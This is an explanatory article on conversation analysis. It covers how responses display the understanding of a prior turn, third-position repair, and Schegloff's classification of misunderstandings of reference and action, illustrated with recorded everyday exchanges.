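# Next-turn displays of understanding and third-position repair in conversation

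## Conversation, shared understanding and repair: the background

A person's reply usually shows how they understood what was just said, and the first speaker can let that understanding stand or correct it. Conversation analysts call a correction at that point third-position repair, because it comes after the original turn and a response based on a misunderstanding of it. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, who developed the standard account, counted such repair among the last regular chances for people in a conversation to discover that they have misunderstood each other. His account also addresses the old question in social theory of how people can share an understanding of what they are saying and doing.

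### How conversation analysts study talk

Harvey Sacks (1935–1975), Schegloff (1937–2024) and Gail Jefferson founded conversation analysis within sociology in the 1960s. Sacks and Schegloff had been graduate students of Erving Goffman, who wrote about face-to-face encounters, and in the same years both were in contact with Harold Garfinkel, who studied common-sense reasoning. According to Goodwin and Heritage's *Conversation Analysis* (1990), sociology and linguistics had both neglected ordinary talk until then. Talcott Parsons, the dominant figure in American sociology, explained conduct by the values people absorb from their culture, and assumed that people with a common language and culture would understand each other. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky argued that actual speech was too degenerate a sample of what speakers know, and that linguists should work with idealised sentences.

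The founders of conversation analysis worked from recordings. Conversation analysts tape or film people who are talking for their own reasons, then transcribe the talk in great detail, including words cut off halfway and silences in tenths of a second. They avoid role play, experiments and invented examples because they think these narrow what people do, and they distrust notes taken on the spot because notes lose the details. The material is often mundane, such as sisters talking on the telephone, a therapy group for teenagers, or janitors talking in a used-furniture shop.

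They study these recordings to try to describe the practices participants use to talk and to make sense of each other's talk. In *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition* (1991), Schegloff named two concerns that go together. One is to explain why a particular episode ran the way it did, in terms that mattered to the people in it. The other is to describe practices that recur across many episodes, and a good test of such a description is whether it makes sense of a single new case.

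A turn is what one participant says, or does in place of talking, before another participant takes over. Listeners follow a turn closely enough to anticipate where it could be complete, such as at the end of a sentence, because someone else may start there. The action of a turn is what the speaker does with it, such as asking, complaining, inviting or joking, and the same words can perform different actions on different occasions. Here, "the first speaker" means the person whose turn is at issue, and "the responder" means the person who answers.

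Turns form sequences, and the simplest sequence is a pair. A question calls for an answer and a greeting for a greeting, at the first opportunity. Sacks and Schegloff called these adjacency pairs. Goodwin and Heritage stress that the rule is a norm, not just a statistical pattern: if someone does not return a greeting, the other person notices, looks for an excuse and may justifiably think badly of them. Many other turns create weaker expectations. After "mm hm", for example, the other person is expected to go on talking but is not obliged to. In either case, the responder has to work out what the first turn was doing to produce a fitting response, so the response can show how they understood that turn.

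### The problem of a shared world

Intersubjectivity is participants' shared understanding of what is being said and done, sufficient for their practical purposes. Social theorists have mostly focused on other problems, above all how people with conflicting interests manage to live together. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) argued that intersubjectivity is more basic than these problems, because people who struggle over authority must already recognise the same things as authority. Without some shared world there would be, in his words, "no conjoint reality at all", and so nothing definite to misunderstand or fight about.

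Social theorists usually explained shared understanding by common culture. In the tradition from Émile Durkheim to Parsons, people learn the same basic categories in childhood and so come to see the world in roughly the same way. On this view, deviance, mental illness or open conflict should follow where that learning fails or where groups learn different things. Theorists rarely spelled out what "common" meant, but Schegloff, following Garfinkel, took it to mean more or less identical contents in separate minds. He compared this to claiming that two early computers hold the same data on their memory drums.

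Garfinkel attacked the idea that shared understanding consists of identical content. When two people spell out what an ordinary sentence meant, they will give different explanations. Somebody then has to reconcile the explanations so that they count as equivalent, but this takes more talk, which needs reconciling in turn, so the process never reaches plainly identical content.

Garfinkel's best-known illustration is a short conversation between a husband and wife that touches on a parking meter, a visit to a store and a pair of loafers that need new heels. The couple understood much that neither of them said, so a transcript of the words alone would be a poor record of their understanding. The University of Regina's *Harold Garfinkel and Ethnomethodology* (2003), a set of lecture notes on these pages, explains that they relied on their shared history and on the order in which things came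 up, and that each was willing to wait for something later in the talk to settle what an earlier remark had meant.

Garfinkel concluded that a common understanding is "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets". An operation is something people carry out. They act in a way that treats some piece of knowledge as shared, and what happens next confirms it, changes it or adds to it. Garfinkel rejected the familiar picture of two overlapping circles, one for what each person knows, in which sharing is a state that either exists before anyone speaks or doesn't. People may still start out knowing a lot, as the couple obviously did about each other, but matching contents are not what makes their understanding shared. Anyone who wants to study shared understanding should therefore look at the procedures by which people show it and check it. Garfinkel called the study of such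 procedures ethnomethodology.

Schegloff accepted most of this but thought something was missing. If interpretive procedures are the only source of order, then what a person did is whatever the interpreters make of it, and the person who did it has no say, even though in a conversation that person is present and can object. He therefore proposed that the convergence that matters is between the person who performs an action and the person who receives it. He also doubted that upbringing could produce shared understanding in the way the older theory claimed. People have to understand an endless variety of remarks in different circumstances, and no childhood could prepare them for each one. Whatever keeps their understandings together must be available during the conversation, in the way people organise talk.

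### Repair

Schegloff was referring to repair, the practices by which participants deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The talk being repaired is called the trouble source. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, chose the term "repair" over "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no mistake, and often leave mistakes alone. In one of their recordings, a woman searches for an acquaintance's surname, asks herself what it was, and comes up with Thompson, without replacing anything she has said. Another speaker begins to say that the bell rang, breaks off and says "the doorbell rang", although "bell" would have been adequate. A cosmetics saleswoman muddles her grammar during a pitch, and neither she nor the customer corrects it. Sacks and Schegloff (2025), in *The Local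 Repair System in Conversation*, a sketch they wrote around 1971, draw the general conclusion that "all talk is repairable."

Starting a repair and completing it are separate steps, and different people can take them. When Ken asks his therapy group whether Al is here today, Dan says yes. Two seconds pass, and Roger asks "He is?" Dan then amends his answer to "well, he was". Roger started that repair and Dan, whose answer was the trouble source, completed it. A speaker can also start a repair that the listener completes, as when the speaker gets stuck on Mr Watts's first name and the listener supplies "Dan". Some repairs fail. On another occasion, Roger asks Ken what he thinks, waits two seconds, gets only "Hm?" and tells him to forget it.

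Repair can start in a small number of places, and they come in a fixed order.

1. In the turn that contains the trouble. The first speaker breaks off and changes something, or adds something in the brief moment after the turn could have ended.
2. In the next turn. The responder signals trouble, with "What?" or "Who?", by repeating part of what they heard, or by offering an interpretation: "You mean…?"
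3. After the response. The first speaker goes back to the original turn, sometimes only to adjust the wording and sometimes because the response has exposed a misunderstanding.

According to Sacks and Schegloff, repairs also become less frequent in this order, with most in the first place and fewest in the third. Schegloff later added a further opportunity for repair, in which the responder makes the repair.

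The order of opportunities for repair favours self-correction. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference, meaning a bias in how the opportunities are distributed, not a personal wish. The first speaker gets the first chance, usually takes it if there is going to be a repair at all, and usually succeeds before the turn is over. Responders seldom interrupt to start a repair, and they often leave a short silence after the turn, which gives the first speaker another chance. When they do start a repair, they mostly just point out the trouble and leave the first speaker to fix it.

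Listeners prompt a speaker to fix an error even when they plainly know the correction themselves. In one example, three children are playing water tag, and Steven, who is "it", counts to ten but says "eleven" instead of "seven". Either girl could correct him at once, but they let him get to ten. Susan then repeats the end of his count as a question, and Steven says it again, still with "eleven". When Nancy asks "Eleven?", he says "seven", and Susan tells him that's better.

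Cases like this are better evidence for the preference than the claim that self-correction is far more common, which the 1977 paper makes without giving counts. The paper allows for one apparent exception. Outright correction by the other person seemed less rare when adults talked to children, though this was an impression from limited material.

Responders are reluctant to start a repair partly for a practical reason. Someone who has understood a turn well enough to correct it has also understood it well enough to give the reply it called for, so they reply. Starting a repair makes sense mainly when the responder has trouble replying because they did not hear the turn or could not make sense of it.

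The availability of repair may also explain why language can be so flexible. In his 1991 chapter, Schegloff pointed out that if listeners can always raise a problem, words need not have a single fixed meaning and sentences need not have only one reading, so people can use idiom and metaphor.

One exchange shows repair in the two earliest places, one straight after the other. Marcia is explaining to her ex-husband, Tony, why their son is flying home instead of driving as planned. She says the top was "ripped off" his car. The car is a convertible with a soft top, so the phrase could mean that somebody tore the roof or stole it. Marcia apparently notices the possible ambiguity, because she immediately explains that somebody "helped themselves". This is a repair in the first place on the list, because she clarifies her own words before Tony has said anything.

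Her explanation is itself a little joke, though, which may be why it does not quite make clear what happened. Tony says "Stolen," offering his understanding for her to check (the second item on the list). After four tenths of a second, Marcia repeats the word to confirm it and adds that it happened right in front of her house. Schegloff used the episode to show how quickly people normally clear up such problems. Speakers take care over their wording and listeners are ready to ask, so the great majority of problems are resolved within a turn or so.

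But both of these repairs depended on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose Marcia had said only that the top was ripped off, hearing nothing ambiguous in it, and Tony had pictured a torn roof and seen no reason to ask. He would have replied, perhaps by asking what it would cost to mend. A turn can seem clear to both people and still be misunderstood, and then neither of them will correct the misunderstanding at the first two places for repair.

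## How a response shows what the previous turn was taken to mean

Conversation analysts hold that nearly every response reveals how the speaker understood the previous turn. If Tony had asked what it would cost to mend the roof, Marcia could have inferred that he was picturing a torn one, though he would only have been asking about money. Van Burgsteden (2023), in *Next-turn proof procedure*, traces the idea to a 1971 conference paper by the anthropologist Michael Moerman and Harvey Sacks. They argued that people in a conversation have to show each other "there and then" whether they have understood. They can't set a test the next day, as a teacher can, so they have to find the evidence in how the conversation continues.

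### How taking turns produces the evidence

John Heritage, who co-wrote the 1990 review of the field, gives an example in a later chapter in which a woman tells a colleague that someone has just vandalised her car. She might be complaining, asking for help or explaining why she is late. The colleague has to reply straight away, and his reply will depend on which of these he thinks she is doing. Telling her not to worry about the time would show her that he took her remark as an excuse, while offering her a lift would show that he took it as a request.

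In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson explained why people can hardly avoid showing how they understood the previous turn. In a conversation, unlike a debate, nobody fixes the order of speakers in advance. The current speaker can choose who goes next, for instance by asking someone a question. If they don't, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on. The same options apply again at each point where the turn could end.

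These rules give people a reason to listen even when they are neither interested nor polite. Someone willing to speak if asked has to follow every turn to find out whether the speaker is asking them, and someone who wants to speak has to check that the speaker is not asking somebody else. Speakers often choose who speaks next by doing something to that person, such as greeting, questioning, insulting or accusing them, so listeners have to work out what the speaker is doing as well as when the turn might end.

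When a listener speaks, the others assume that the new turn deals with the one just before it. Sacks and his co-authors write that "a turn's talk will be heard as directed to a prior turn's talk" unless its speaker does something special to point elsewhere. People can infer something about a turn from the response to it only because of this default. It also makes even an irrelevant reply look like a strange answer, so the first speaker may wonder what the responder thought the question was.

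Speakers often word a response so that its connection to the previous turn is plain. In one of the 1974 recordings, a speaker says he wouldn't have the time to waste on people he doesn't really "dig". The responder begins, "And you consider it wasting", referring to just talking and being with somebody. The "and" and the borrowed word "wasting" tie the response to the previous turn, and they show that the responder took the first speaker to mean that ordinary company is a waste. The first speaker says yes, if you have nothing going on you're just wasting your time.

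A turn can also respond to something earlier than the previous turn, but the speaker has to help the listener recognize this. In a telephone call that Heritage discusses, Lesley asks her mother whether she got her garlic tablets and whether she has started taking them. Her mother says she started today, and Lesley says, "Oh well done." Her mother then says, "Garlic and parsley." This makes little sense as a reply to praise. By repeating "garlic," her mother directs Lesley back to her first question, five turns earlier, where she had described the tablets incompletely. Lesley says that's right, which shows that she heard "Garlic and parsley" as a small correction.

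The participants are the first to use this evidence. According to Sacks and colleagues, it also helps explain why, in a group, the next turn so often goes back to the person who spoke before the current speaker. That person has just heard how someone understood them and, if they find that understanding unacceptable, has a reason to speak again at once. Researchers can use the same evidence when they analyse a recording. They call this the next-turn proof procedure, although van Burgsteden thinks "proof" is an unfortunate word because it suggests something definitive.

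In his 1984 book *Garfinkel and Ethnomethodology*, Heritage called the arrangement as a whole an "architecture of intersubjectivity". Garfinkel had described common understanding as an operation but had left open where in a conversation people carry it out. On Heritage's account, they do it turn by turn, in places that the organisation of talk supplies, whether or not they are thinking about understanding. These places may be much the same everywhere even if people's ideas about them differ. *The architecture of intersubjectivity revisited*, from Enfield, Kockelman and Sidnell (2014), stresses that communities have different norms for interpreting each other, and apparently different views on how far anyone can know another person's mind.

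### How much a single word can show

Schegloff used a very ordinary exchange to show how much a response contains. One person says, "How are you?" The other says, "Fine." The first says, "That's good."

Starting to speak shows that the responder took the first speaker's turn to be possibly finished, and answering shows that they took it as a question. The answer describes how they are, which suits a "who, where, how" question, whereas a question like "Are you well?" would call for a yes or no. The responder also chose "fine" when they could have said "terrible" or "wonderful", or begun a story about their week. This choice shows how full an answer they thought the first speaker wanted, given the kind of conversation and how well the two people knew each other.

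"That's good" likewise shows how the first speaker understood "Fine". It shows that they took it as a complete answer addressed to them, rather than as muttering or a comment to someone else in the room. The approval treats "Fine" as good news. By leaving it at that, the first speaker also shows they understood that the responder was passing up an opportunity to say more.

Some of these layers are easier to see than others. Almost any word in reply would have shown that the responder thought the question was over. A stranger reading the transcript could miss the responder's judgement about how full an answer was wanted. Someone who knew that the responder had been seriously ill might hear "Fine" as a refusal to discuss it. Schegloff is careful to write that speakers "can" show these understandings, not that every "Fine" shows all of them to everyone.

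Sometimes a turn performs two actions, and the responder has to decide what to do about both. Anita Pomerantz, who studied how people agree and disagree, recorded someone remarking that it was a beautiful day out and adding, "isn't it?" As van Burgsteden explains, the remark gives an opinion of the weather, and people usually answer an opinion with one of their own. The "isn't it?" asks for confirmation. The other person answered, "Yeh it's just gorgeous." "Yeh" confirms, and the rest gives the responder's own opinion, which shows that the responder noticed both actions. If the responder had stopped after "Yeh", the first speaker could have concluded that the responder had heard little more than a request to confirm.

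Schegloff points out that people show their understanding as a by-product of answering, agreeing, requesting and so on. The person who said "gorgeous" was agreeing about the weather, and nobody in either exchange was trying to demonstrate comprehension. Speakers do sometimes take a turn mainly to check an understanding, as Tony does with "Stolen", but such turns are the exception.

The understanding that a response shows as a by-product can be surprisingly precise. In another of Heritage's examples, a mother tells her daughter Katherine that "we had a burglar" last night. Katherine says, "Really," and asks whether he took anything. She does not sound dismayed or assume that anything is missing. The linguist Paul Drew connects this to her mother's choice of word. A burglar is a person who means to steal, whereas a burglary is a theft that has happened, and Katherine's question fits the first.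 Her mother confirms that he took nothing. In asking the obvious next question, Katherine also showed how she had understood "burglar."

Responses let people keep checking that they understand each other without pausing the conversation to do so. *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* (Mondada, 2011) describes two constant preferences, one for moving the talk forward and one for making sure that people understand each other. A fitting response usually satisfies both. If the responder had to paraphrase every turn before answering it, the talk would hardly move forward. The drawback is that the first speaker has to infer the responder's understanding from a response made for another purpose, and different understandings can lead to the same words.

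### Claiming and demonstrating understanding

Sacks discussed this difference in strength in his lectures. A person claims understanding by saying or implying that they understand, and demonstrates it by producing something that only a particular understanding would yield. Sacks illustrated the difference with an invented example, which Mondada retells. Someone asks a visitor where they are staying, and the visitor says, "Pacific Palisades." The other person could respond, "Oh, at the west side of town," or "Oh, Pacific Palisades."

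A listener must know roughly where Pacific Palisades is to describe it in other words, but anyone who hears the name can repeat it. Sacks therefore counted the redescription as a demonstration of understanding and the repeat as only a claim of it.

Demonstrations of understanding are useful even when they are wrong. If the person had said, "Oh, in the center of town," the visitor would have learned of the misunderstanding and could have corrected it. A repeat would have hidden the mistake. Responders who demonstrate their understanding, rather than merely claim it, risk showing that they are wrong, but they give the first speaker better information.

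Saying "I understand" is the most explicit way to claim understanding, but it shows very little about what the person understood. Mondada borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's point that "understand" behaves like "win" and not like "play". Saying that one has won reports a result without describing the game. People also say that they understand in order to lead into a complaint or close a task, and they may say that they don't understand in order to resist what someone is proposing. "Oh" is a milder claim to have just learned or realised something, but Schegloff warned in his 1991 chapter that saying it takes up a position in the conversation and need not reflect anything that happened in the person's mind.

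A listener who says "mm hm" halfway through a story claims to understand it, but demonstrates only that they think the speaker has more to say. They could have taken a proper turn at that point, or asked what something meant, and they did neither. Goodwin and Heritage similarly describe "mm hm" as showing that the listener takes the talk so far to be incomplete. Sacks noted that when the story ends, listeners are in a position to show what they took from it, and that they sometimes do so with a proverb. "Mm hm" at that point might well suggest that the listener hadn't realized the story was over.

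Sacks distinguished two kinds of response, but responses can also be roughly ordered by how many different understandings could have led to each one. The fewer there are, the more the first speaker learns about how their turn was understood.

| Response | What the first speaker can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Mm hm" | The responder thinks there is more to come and is not asking for clarification | What the responder makes of the content |
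| "I see" | The responder claims to have understood | Which understanding they have reached |
| A repeat of the words | The responder heard those words | Whether the words mean anything to them |
| A fitted answer | What the responder thinks the turn was doing, and often what they think it was about | Any difference in understanding that would not change the answer |
| A bodily action | Anything from very little (a nod) to a good deal (using the right control) | Whether the person also grasps the explanation behind the action |

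The order is approximate, because how much a response reveals depends heavily on the circumstances. A fitted "yes" can reveal less than a well-chosen repeat if almost any understanding of the question would have produced a "yes". Actions have no fixed place in the order. A nod reveals about as much as "mm hm", while passing the correct tool shows which tool the listener thought the speaker was asking for.

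### Showing understanding with the body

Mondada's own recording shows how closely people read such actions. Marie, a customer, is collecting a new car from a French garage. Jan, the dealer, is sitting beside her and explaining a button on the steering wheel. Each press brings up different information on a small screen, such as the distance driven or average fuel consumption. A camera on the dashboard recorded both their faces.

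Jan points to the button, presses it and begins to explain the first item. Marie looks at the button and then at the screen, so she has connected the two. While he is still explaining, she takes hold of the wheel. Jan has turned to watch her. Near the end of his explanation she raises her eyebrows, and when they are at their highest she says, "Ah." As soon as her face changes, Jan looks back at the dashboard, and he starts on the second item while she is still commenting on the first.

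The second item goes less smoothly. Jan tells Marie to go ahead and press, and she does. He explains the new figure on the screen and looks at her, but her face does not move and she says nothing. He rephrases the explanation. He finishes and looks away only when she nods slowly.

Marie's press was exactly what Jan had told her to do, so it showed that she had understood the instruction. The change on the screen made that obvious to both of them. But Jan evidently did not take the press to show that she had understood the figure, and he kept going until she gave a sign of that too. Mondada finds a similar distinction in research on classrooms, where teachers accept that a student can do a task and still doubt that the student has understood it.

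The remaining three items support this reading. The third is brief. Marie presses, Jan names the figure, and she blinks and says, "D'accord." After the fourth and fifth explanations she is slow to respond, and each time Jan adds a little more until she nods. So in three cases out of five he made his explanation longer when he saw no sign of understanding. This is a single lesson between two people, and nobody can directly observe what Marie grasped at any moment. But Mondada's interpretation is based on what Jan did when he saw raised eyebrows, not on a guess about what they meant, and he did much the same thing each time.

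The recording also shows Marie displaying her understanding of the first item in stages. She looked, took hold of the wheel, raised her eyebrows and then spoke, and Jan could follow her progress before she said a word. Deppermann (2015), in *Retrospection and understanding in interaction*, argues that understanding in conversation generally extends over time like this. People know from the order of turns when to expect a sign of understanding, and languages have expressions suited to each point in that order. For example, "Who?" works immediately after the turn that caused the trouble but would be puzzling much later.

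Deppermann adds the condition that people must be able to respond to each other locally and must expect each other to do so. Conversation usually meets this condition. A formal debate may not, because the order of speakers is set beforehand, and a debater whose opponent has misread an argument may have to wait until the opponent finishes speaking to say so.

### Turn, response and the first speaker's next move

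A response tells the first speaker how the responder understood the turn. It does not tell the responder whether that understanding was right. For this the responder has to wait and see what the first speaker does next. Heritage calls the result a "three-step model of intersubjectivity":

1. The first speaker produces a turn.
2. The responder replies, and the first speaker can see from the reply how the responder took the turn.
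3. The first speaker goes on, accepting that understanding or correcting it, and the responder can see which.

After the second turn, the first speaker may know that they agree on what the first turn meant, but the responder can only assume it. After the third turn, both can know, and each can hold the other to that understanding. This is why Heritage argues that shared understanding is public and takes time to establish. It requires at least three turns, even when nothing goes wrong.

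Speakers seldom accept a responder's understanding by saying "Yes, that's what I meant." In the exchange about how someone is, "That's good" is the third step. The speaker expresses approval of the answer and, by carrying on in the ordinary way, also lets the responder's understanding of the question stand. "That's good" also responds to "Fine", which makes it the second step of another cycle. Because almost every turn serves in several cycles at once, people continually update their understandings with no extra effort.

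Because a response shows how the previous turn was understood, it also makes it possible to correct a misunderstanding. Schegloff and Sacks wrote in 1973 that by inspecting a response, the first speaker can see "that while the second thought he understood, indeed he misunderstood". Only the first speaker can notice this, because only they can compare the response with what they were trying to do.

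When a health visitor called on a family with a new baby, in a visit recorded at their home, the parents responded differently to the same remark. The baby is chewing something, and the health visitor says that he's enjoying it. The father agrees that he certainly is. The mother says that he's not hungry, because he's just had his bottle. Heritage points out that the father treats the remark as a pleasant observation, while the mother defends herself, as if the health visitor might be suggesting that she had not fed her son enough. He thinks the difference probably reflects who was responsible for looking after the baby.

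The health visitor has now heard two understandings of her remark. If she had only been admiring the baby, she could reassure the mother, and if she suspected that he was hungry, she could pursue it. Instead, after half a second, she says that they are feeding him on Cow and Gate Premium, a brand of baby milk. This leaves the mother to decide what the remark was about.

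## What gets misunderstood: references and actions

The health visitor never said whether the mother had misunderstood her, but in other recordings the first speaker does point out a misunderstanding. In *Some sources of misunderstanding in talk-in-interaction*, Schegloff (1987) sorted a number of these cases by what the responder got wrong. Some responders mistook what the first speaker was referring to, such as thinking of shelters when the question was about roads. Others mistook what the first speaker was doing, and took a joke for a question or a goodbye for a complaint.

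### How Schegloff collected the misunderstandings

Schegloff was collecting third-position repairs, which speakers often word as "No, I don't mean X, I mean Y." Each repair came with the misunderstanding that had prompted it, so he also acquired a collection of misunderstandings as a by-product.

At the time, most research on misunderstanding dealt with encounters between members of different social groups, such as a white teacher and a black pupil, or a social worker and a welfare recipient. The more powerful person in these encounters often fails to notice the misunderstanding and comes away more convinced that members of the other group are slow or difficult. Schegloff thought the subject important, but he pointed out that people probably talk most with members of their own groups, and misunderstand them too. Even when a cultural difference causes a misunderstanding, researchers still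 have to explain what it disrupted in the conversation. Often it leads a listener to mistake one action for another, which can also happen between people from the same group, such as two sisters.

An advantage of the collection is that the participants identify the misunderstandings themselves. The first speaker says that the responder has misunderstood, and the responder generally then gives a different response. But Schegloff warned that his examples were neither exhaustive nor representative, and he gave no counts. The examples could hardly be representative given how he found them, since the collection leaves out misunderstandings that speakers prevented, that responders cleared up by asking, that nobody noticed, or that the first speaker let pass. It can therefore show that a kind of misunderstanding occurs, but not how common it is.

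### Mistaken references

Just after a hurricane, the press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He points to places on a map. She says that she means the roads, not the shelters. The engineer had understood that she wanted information, so she corrects only his misunderstanding of what "ones" referred to.

The word "ones" could refer to almost anything, but people also misunderstand explicit words. A fire dispatcher asks a man reporting a fire for his house number, and the man replies that there is no phone. The dispatcher says, "Sir?" and the man says there is no phone at all. He gives the number only after the dispatcher repeats that he means the house number.

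In a third case, the misunderstanding is about how much a word covers. Belle is visiting the city where her old friend Alice lives, and Alice suggests they have a bite to eat together. Belle tells her, "Don't prepare anything." Alice replies that she isn't going to prepare, they'll just have whatever there is, which shows that she has heard the usual polite instruction to a host not to go to any trouble. Belle says no, she doesn't mean that. She wants no meal at all, because she will be spending the day with another friend and they will go out to lunch, so a cup of coffee would be fine.

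Schegloff classifies this exchange as a problem of reference, because the two women differ over what "prepare" covers. The category fits a little awkwardly. Belle's meaning was not strictly literal either, since somebody has to prepare the coffee, and Alice mistook a real restriction for a courtesy, which is close to misunderstanding what Belle was doing.

### Serious or not

In Schegloff's other class, which he calls problematic sequential implicativeness, the responder mistakes the action of the turn. Thanks call for an acknowledgement and a complaint may call for an excuse or an apology, so a responder who mistakes one for the other gives the wrong kind of response. Robles (2017), in *Misunderstanding as a resource in interaction*, draws a related contrast between mistaken references, which people treat as simple to repair, and mistaken inferences, which can be more fraught.

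A listener can misunderstand an action by misjudging whether the speaker is serious. Sacks observed that a joke is simple to respond to, because laughter is appropriate whether the joke takes the form of an insult, a promise or anything else. If the speaker is serious, the listener has to work out what the speaker is doing with the remark. Schegloff widened "joke" to "nonserious" because people can be unserious in other ways, which may call for a response other than laughter.

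Two college friends, Ava and Bee, are talking on the telephone for the first time in a long while. They are still asking how each other is when Ava interrupts to ask if Bee got a parking place this morning. Bee was always complaining about parking, and Schegloff interprets the question as Ava's way of showing that she remembers. Bee says, "A parking place?" and then "Where?" She is evidently trying to make sense of the question so that she can answer it. Ava says that she was just kidding, which tells Bee both that the question was a joke and that it no longer needs an answer.

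It is not always so clear that the speaker was joking from the start. In Schegloff (2001), *Getting serious*, Carol joins her friends without the ice cream sandwich they were expecting, and Sherri points this out. Carol says she decided her body didn't need it. Sherri says theirs did. When Carol offers to buy some for everybody, Sherri says she's kidding. Carol plays along, whining like a child that she wants one, and somebody laughs. Carol then explains that they didn't even have any Tab, a diet drink, and that this was all she could find. Schegloff infers from this second excuse that Carol still heard a real complaint in Sherri's words.

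By saying "I'm kidding," Sherri therefore tells Carol how to treat the complaint from now on, but this does not prove that she was joking when she made it. *Serious or non-serious?* (2011) describes a similar practice in Finnish, in which speakers use a doubled expression, roughly "joke-joke," to move away from a position they seemed to hold seriously.

The opposite mistake also occurs. Jim and Bonnie, both fifteen, are talking on the telephone around Christmas when Jim's mother, in the background, tells him to thank Bonnie for her card. He does, and Bonnie laughs and says she heard. She has treated his thanks as obedience to his mother, which needs no acknowledgement. Jim says, "Yeah, really," and thanks her again, and this time she says, "Sure." After a short silence she adds that she hadn't expected the card to arrive, because she didn't know his zip code.

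"Really" shows that the problem is whether Jim meant the words, since Bonnie had obviously heard and understood them. "Sure" is the normal response to thanks, and the remark about the zip code suggests that she wasn't just being polite in turn. Bonnie's first understanding was reasonable, because Jim was doing what his mother had told him to do. He may also have been grateful, and in his correction he insists that he was, without denying that he was obeying his mother.

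### Hearing a complaint

Agnes and Portia are sisters in their fifties who have repeatedly failed to get together. Late in a telephone call, Portia says, "Well, honey? I'll probably see you one of these days." Schegloff thinks she was starting to end the call. Agnes agrees and then says that she just couldn't get down there. People give excuses in response to complaints, so Portia can tell that Agnes has heard another complaint about their not meeting. Portia says she knows, and corrects the misunderstanding by saying what she was not doing, which was asking Agnes to come down.

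Agnes continues her excuse anyway, saying that she didn't have five minutes yesterday, so the denial has not visibly changed her mind. She may have been too far into the excuse to stop, or she may have thought that Portia really was a little reproachful. The recording is better evidence that Portia denied complaining than that she hadn't complained.

A similar misunderstanding occurs in the teenagers' therapy group. Dan, the therapist, remarks that Al tends to pull one or two people over to his side, that this is part of his "power drive", and that he can't quite do it on his own yet. Roger says, "Well so do I." By claiming the supposed fault for himself, Roger shows that he heard the remark as criticism of his friend. Dan answers that he's not criticizing. Dan's wording made the mistake easy, since "power drive" and "can't quite do it" sound like faults.

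In his examples, Schegloff found people hearing complaints where the speaker denied making one, but not the reverse, or at least not regularly. He suggested that listeners may favour interpreting remarks as complaints. He had described a possible case of the reverse in a 1972 lecture, published as *On some questions and ambiguities in conversation*. A wife asks her husband why they have to go to another couple's house. He replies that their own small daughter can go out more easily than the other couple's children. As both later noticed, she could have been complaining about the other couple, in which case his sensible explanation amounted to siding with them.

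The wife did not correct him at the time. Schegloff saw that listeners may miss complaints just as often as they imagine them, but that speakers may not correct them when they do. It is easier to say "I'm not criticizing" than to insist that one was. A collection of repairs therefore cannot show whether a kind of misunderstanding rarely happens or is just rarely corrected.

### A phrase as a whole or from its parts

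Some phrases have one meaning that a listener can build up from the words and another that belongs to the phrase as a whole. Sacks called these constructive and composite understandings, to avoid the arguments over "literal" and "idiomatic". The same phrase can perform different actions depending on which way it is understood.

Mr Greenberg has called a suicide prevention centre to talk about getting help, and he complains to a staff member about a woman at his clinic who kept him waiting. The staff member says, "Well, what are you going to do, Mr. Greenberg." He replies, "Well that's true," and adds that a charity patient has to take what's handed out. One can't agree with a request for information, so he must have heard the phrase as a set expression meaning that nothing can be done. The staff member says no, about yourself, and reminds him that he had been thinking of having himself admitted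 to a state hospital, which makes it clear that the phrase was a question about his plans.

Schegloff's second example is less certain. A woman tells a radio host that she has become afraid to drive over bridges. He asks what she's afraid of, and she says she doesn't know. He then asks what kind of fear it is, and whether she thinks she'll drive off the edge or get hit. Schegloff argues that people are supposed to know what is in their own minds, so her "I don't know" fits better as agreement with a dismissive "there's nothing to be afraid of" than as an answer. But she might have been unable to explain a phobia, whereas Mr Greenberg's "that's true" is much harder to read as an answer.

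In both cases, the words taken as a set phrase also dismiss the caller's trouble. Schegloff therefore couldn't tell whether listeners tend to hear set phrases or tend to hear rejection. He called the second tendency "a kind of mechanism for paranoia". Few phrases have this double character, and he had only these two examples.

### Misunderstanding on purpose

People also misunderstand deliberately, as a joke, before answering properly. Schegloff calls this practice "joke first". James and Vic, both janitors, are talking in a used-furniture shop while James opens his mail and finds his income tax refund. Vic asks whether he got his "thing" today. James asks what, then asks, "My thing?" and says that he keeps his thing with him all the time. He has taken the word to mean his penis, and his two questions set up the joke.

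Vic tells James that he's not talking about that, and Mike, who works in the shop, joins in to explain what Vic means. They are correcting a misunderstanding that James does not have. James, who has kept a straight face until now, roars with laughter. He then says he knew what Vic meant and was just kidding.

Vic and Mike responded to James's joke with an explanation instead of a laugh. This doesn't necessarily mean they were fooled. Jefferson had noticed that people can correct a deliberate misunderstanding as a way of refusing to laugh at it.

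When the joke works, the joker gets a laugh and then turns serious. Bee, whose evening classes start late, hears about Ava's timetable and jokes that she goes in late every day. Ava laughs a little, and Bee then says no, her early class today is at four thirty. Her "no" marks the end of the joke rather than rejecting anything Ava has said. Schegloff (2001) found that speakers use "no" this way even when nobody has laughed. For example, a student named Mark says he's planning "a religious thing", by which he means getting drunk with a friend on Sunday afternoon. Nobody reacts. He hesitates, says no, and explains that his friend's ex-boyfriend is getting married and she'll be depressed.

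People sometimes joke by faking the kinds of misunderstanding that also happen for real. When Dan asks what Ken is going to do about his unsatisfactory schoolwork, Ken says he'll give "it" to his parents to sign, as if Dan had meant the notice from the school. The engineer misunderstood "ones" in the same way. Another student, asked if he studies the Tiwi, a people of northern Australia, pretends to have heard "tea leaves" and talks about telling fortunes.

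### Why speakers can recognise a misunderstanding

A speaker who has been misunderstood can usually work back from the response to the meaning that would have produced it, despite already having their own meaning in mind. Portia saw at once that Agnes had heard a complaint, and Belle saw how Alice had understood "prepare". Schegloff concluded in his 1992 article that misunderstandings follow from other meanings the words could sensibly have had on that occasion, rather than being random.

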